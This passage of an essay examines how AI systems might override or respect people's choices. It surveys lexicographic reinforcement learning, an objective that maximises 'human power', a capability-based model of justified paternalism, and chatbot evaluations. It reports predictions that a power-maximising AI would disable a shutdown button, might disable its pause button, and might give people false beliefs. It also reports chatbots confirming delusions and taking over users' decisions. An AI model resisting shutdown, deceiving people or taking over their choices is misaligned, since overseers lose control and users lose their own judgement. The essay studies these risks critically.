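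Small losses can also build up, because the slack applies again at every decision. For a fixed slack, Skalse and colleagues prove only that the total shortfall on the first objective is at most the slack divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, this bound is a hundred times the slack. If each of the superintelligence's 20 treatments took 5% of the woman's remaining autonomy, every treatment would fall within the slack, but her autonomy would end up at about 0.36.

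The researchers tested their algorithms on tasks in which safety came first. In one, a program had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and one time in ten it moved in a random direction. One lexicographic algorithm was the safest of all those tested, but it earned no reward because it mostly stayed near the start. Two others usually reached the goal. An AI that put autonomy first might likewise offer nobody any treatment, because that would be the safest way to avoid violating anyone's autonomy.

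In another task, the program had to drive through a busy junction. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions much better than a program acting at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. This would be worrying if the first objective were autonomy, because an AI that couldn't learn which acts respected people's decisions would still pursue their health.

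Other methods set a fixed limit, such as a maximum expected cost, and maximise reward within it. Such a limit on lost autonomy would act as a floor on autonomy. Skalse and colleagues think their approach is better when nobody knows how much safety is achievable. Designers can also combine the two ideas, as in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If autonomy took priority only until it reached 0.80, for example, 0.80 would again act as a floor.

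### An AI that tries to make people powerful

None of these methods includes a way to measure autonomy. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should promote something close to it, which they call power, meaning people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Their AI does not try to work out what anyone wants, because preferences change and are hard to infer from behavior.

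For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability V that she would achieve it if she tried, given what she knows, how reliably she chooses and what other people are likely to do. It raises each V to a power ζ (2 in the paper's experiment) and adds up the results to get X. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of X. Someone who can with certainty bring about any one of eight outcomes has an X of 8 and a power of 3 bits.

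Heitzig and Potham build in aversion to risk by squaring the probabilities, which makes unreliable options count for less. A choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, or 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives an X of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

To combine people's power at a given moment, the AI adds up 1/X for everyone, raises the total to an exponent slightly above 1, and makes the result negative. It then tries to maximise the sum of these scores over time, giving later moments slightly less weight. The exponent favours spreading power evenly over time. The AI maximises only "softly", meaning that it usually but not always picks the option with the best score. This should limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important.

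Because 1/X levels off as X grows, extra options matter most to people who have few. If one person falls from two options to one, her 1/X rises from 0.5 to 1, and no gain to any one other person who already had two options can offset that. This resembles discontinuity, but it applies between people and protects her only against a gain to one other person. If two other people each went from two options to eight, the AI would let her fall to one option, because the total of 1/X would still drop from 1.5 to 1.25.

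### When health and power conflict

Health has no term of its own in this objective. It counts only through the goals it lets people achieve, so the AI would protect the woman's health for the sake of her power. Suppose she is 40 and will live to 90 either way. She has 100 options a year while she is healthy, but will have only four once she falls ill at 80. Now imagine a much more intrusive treatment that would prevent the illness but leave her with 25 options a year from now on. Ignoring the exponent and the discount on later years, her score is −(40/100 + 10/4) = −2.9 without the treatment and −(50/25) = −2 with it. The AI would take away three-quarters of her options for forty years to spare her ten years with very few. (The numbers are invented.)

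This is close to giving priority to lifetime autonomy, with extra concern for a person's worst years. It also treats all goals alike. If the woman had planned her life around its natural length, the treatment would remove what Wall calls a vital option, but an AI without information about her goals would count this as only one lost possibility among many.

The objective does give the AI some reason to listen to her. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to commit publicly to responding to certain commands in certain ways, because people have more power when they know what their commands will do. They also expect it to check before carrying out an order. In one simple model, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks for confirmation twice and then obeys.

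But they think the AI would give someone the means to harm herself only if it judged her rational enough and predicted that she would most probably not use them that way. Suppose she has eight options, and using a dangerous ninth would leave her with just one for the rest of her life. With the same simplifications as before, the AI should give her the ninth only if the chance of her using it is below 1 in 64. A person who seriously wanted the dangerous option would therefore be the least likely to get it.

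The AI might also limit people's options because they choose badly. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably someone picks what she wants. If ζ is 2, someone with a β of 3 would get about 19 options, and someone with a β of 2 would get about six. Even with the best number of options, each would get what she wanted only slightly more than half the time. Wall also thinks that more options can be worse, but he would ask which options suited the person's own plans.

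The AI might also trade away some of her control over it. Heitzig and Potham expect it to keep a pause button working but usually to disable a button that would destroy it, since it couldn't help anyone afterwards. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because the AI would cause them only when doing so increased total human power. Sparrow would presumably object that people who can't switch the AI off have a master, however much it helps them.

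All of these predictions come from analysing simplified situations. In the one experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in each of five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help someone without guessing their goal. But the experiment involved only one person and no danger to health, so it can't show how the objective would work in a case like the woman's. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

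### Help that serves a person's own plans

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) start from a person's own goals. They use Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. Two people with the same books have different capabilities if only one of them can read.

London and Heidari set two conditions that any permissible interaction with a person must meet. It must leave her able to live above a minimum level in every basic capability, such as bodily health, practical reason and control over her environment. It must also respect the lives that are best by her own values. A life counts as best if every available alternative that is better for one of her goals is worse for another. If an interaction makes such a life unavailable to her, it must leave her with one that serves each of her goals at least as well.

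Suppose the woman has two goals, staying healthy and living a life of natural length. Accepting the treatment is best for the first goal and refusing it is best for the second, so both lives are among her best. Imposing the treatment removes the life in which she refuses, and the remaining life does worse on natural length. Imposing it therefore fails the condition about her best lives, whether it adds ten healthy years or a thousand. Offering the treatment meets the condition because she can still refuse.

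This test protects her refusal as firmly as lexical priority would, but it doesn't put autonomy above her other goals. An AI that damaged her health to make her more self-directed would also fail the test. The test also avoids putting her goals on a single scale. London and Heidari think a single scale relies on the controversial assumption that it is never wrong in itself to make someone trade off any aspect of her life. The drawback is that even a trivial loss on one goal rules out an enormous gain on another, unless she chooses the exchange herself.

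If the woman had refused on a whim and none of her goals was at stake, the 90-year life might do at least as well on all of them. To decide when somebody may override an apparent choice, London and Heidari use an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them means to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. London and Heidari think that such interference is justified only if it passes four tests:

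- The helper knows what the person would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly about his own goals.
- The person is unaware of some fact that would lead him to choose it.
- The helper can't tell him in time.
- The interference does no more harm than the mistake risks.

Pulling the man off the train is soft paternalism and passes the tests, but injuring him to keep him off it would fail the last one. The woman's treatment fails because she isn't missing any fact, and her doctors have plenty of time to talk to her. A relative who secretly monitors an elderly person's home to keep her safe may fail too if the elderly person cares more about privacy than safety, because the relative has then imposed his own weighting of the two, as in Pugh's objection to Conly.

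London and Heidari say that society could reasonably prohibit some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the prohibition met their criteria for justified paternalism. But a climber who understands the danger isn't missing a relevant fact, so it is hard to see how a ban could meet those criteria. To defend it, they would have to say that her wish to climb didn't reflect her considered values, but a paternalist could say that about almost anyone.

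Their examples of justified paternalism by AI include software that stops someone from sending messages while drunk and a system that blocks scam calls to an elderly person. In both cases, the person installs the system for herself. By Dworkin's definition this isn't paternalism, because she has consented to the restriction in advance, much as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast.

London and Heidari think that justified paternalism is rare and that helpers will often misjudge what people value. They intend their model to give ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary, and say it isn't currently meant to be turned into code that checks an AI's behaviour automatically.

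### Instructions in ordinary language

Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in words. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its AI model Claude to have. Its simplest summary is that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world."

Balancing aims like these case by case resembles Wiggins's view that no single rate of exchange holds in every situation. If the woman asked for help drafting a letter refusing the treatment, it would be helpful to write it, but it might be thoughtful to check first that she knew what she was giving up. A good doctor could do both, but good doctors might disagree about how hard to press her.

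When Anthropic announced Claude's constitution, it said that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. So finding out how an AI treats people's choices requires testing the AI as well as reading its instructions.

### Testing how chatbots treat people's choices

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, such as correcting misinformation and asking questions when a request is unclear. For each kind, one AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another graded the replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

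Two of the six bear directly on paternalism. In one set of tests, the user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. A model scores well if it leaves the decision to her. In the other, the user has a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts her value and doesn't steer her towards the benefit. The table gives average scores for three developers' models.

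| Developer | Leaves important decisions to the user | Accepts the user's unusual value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% | 25.1% |
| Meta | 30.3% | 56.2% |
| xAI | 17.8% | 52.0% |
| All 25 models | 39.2% | 42.1% |

Anthropic's models were the most likely to hand a decision back to the user, but the least likely to accept an unusual value. So a model can leave a decision to someone without respecting what she cares about. The woman needs both, but especially respect for what she cares about, because wanting a life of natural length is unusual and conflicts with an ordinary benefit. Still, how a model responds to palindromes may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a refusal of medical treatment.

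The tests about important decisions also favor one view of autonomy, because they reward protecting local autonomy, sometimes at the expense of global autonomy. The imaginary users ask the model to decide for them and explain why, citing reasons such as stress. The novelist who asked her doctor to choose a treatment did much the same. A model that chose for her would lose points, even though it had helped her live by her own plan.

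People disagree about such cases as well. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade 900 of the replies. Individuals' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The tests were in English and each covered only a single reply, and the researchers warn developers against treating the scores as a target. Newer models did not always do better. On a test of whether models decline to become a user's partner or adviser, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

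### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a conversation seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured whether it had the potential to disempower her. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings they checked were within one level of a human's rating.

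Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some people asked Claude dozens of times to write their romantic messages word for word, and appeared to send them with little or no change.

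Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found that people had acted against their own values in about 0.018% of conversations, for example when someone sent a message Claude had written and later said "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the study used Claude to rate Anthropic's own product, so an independent check would be useful.

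By their definition, someone who follows an AI's advice all day loses nothing as long as her beliefs are accurate and her actions express her values. Valdman would agree, but Pugh would say she had lost the use of her own judgement, a loss the study could miss. Neither study tests what an AI would do if it could force someone to accept its help, because a chatbot can only advise.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave Claude approving ratings more often in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than in conversations in general. Developers often train models partly on such judgements, so they may be teaching the models to take over decisions that people will later wish they had made themselves. The researchers allow that the ratings could also reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user will regret deferring,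 since the novelist and the person who later regretted a message might both have given one at the time.
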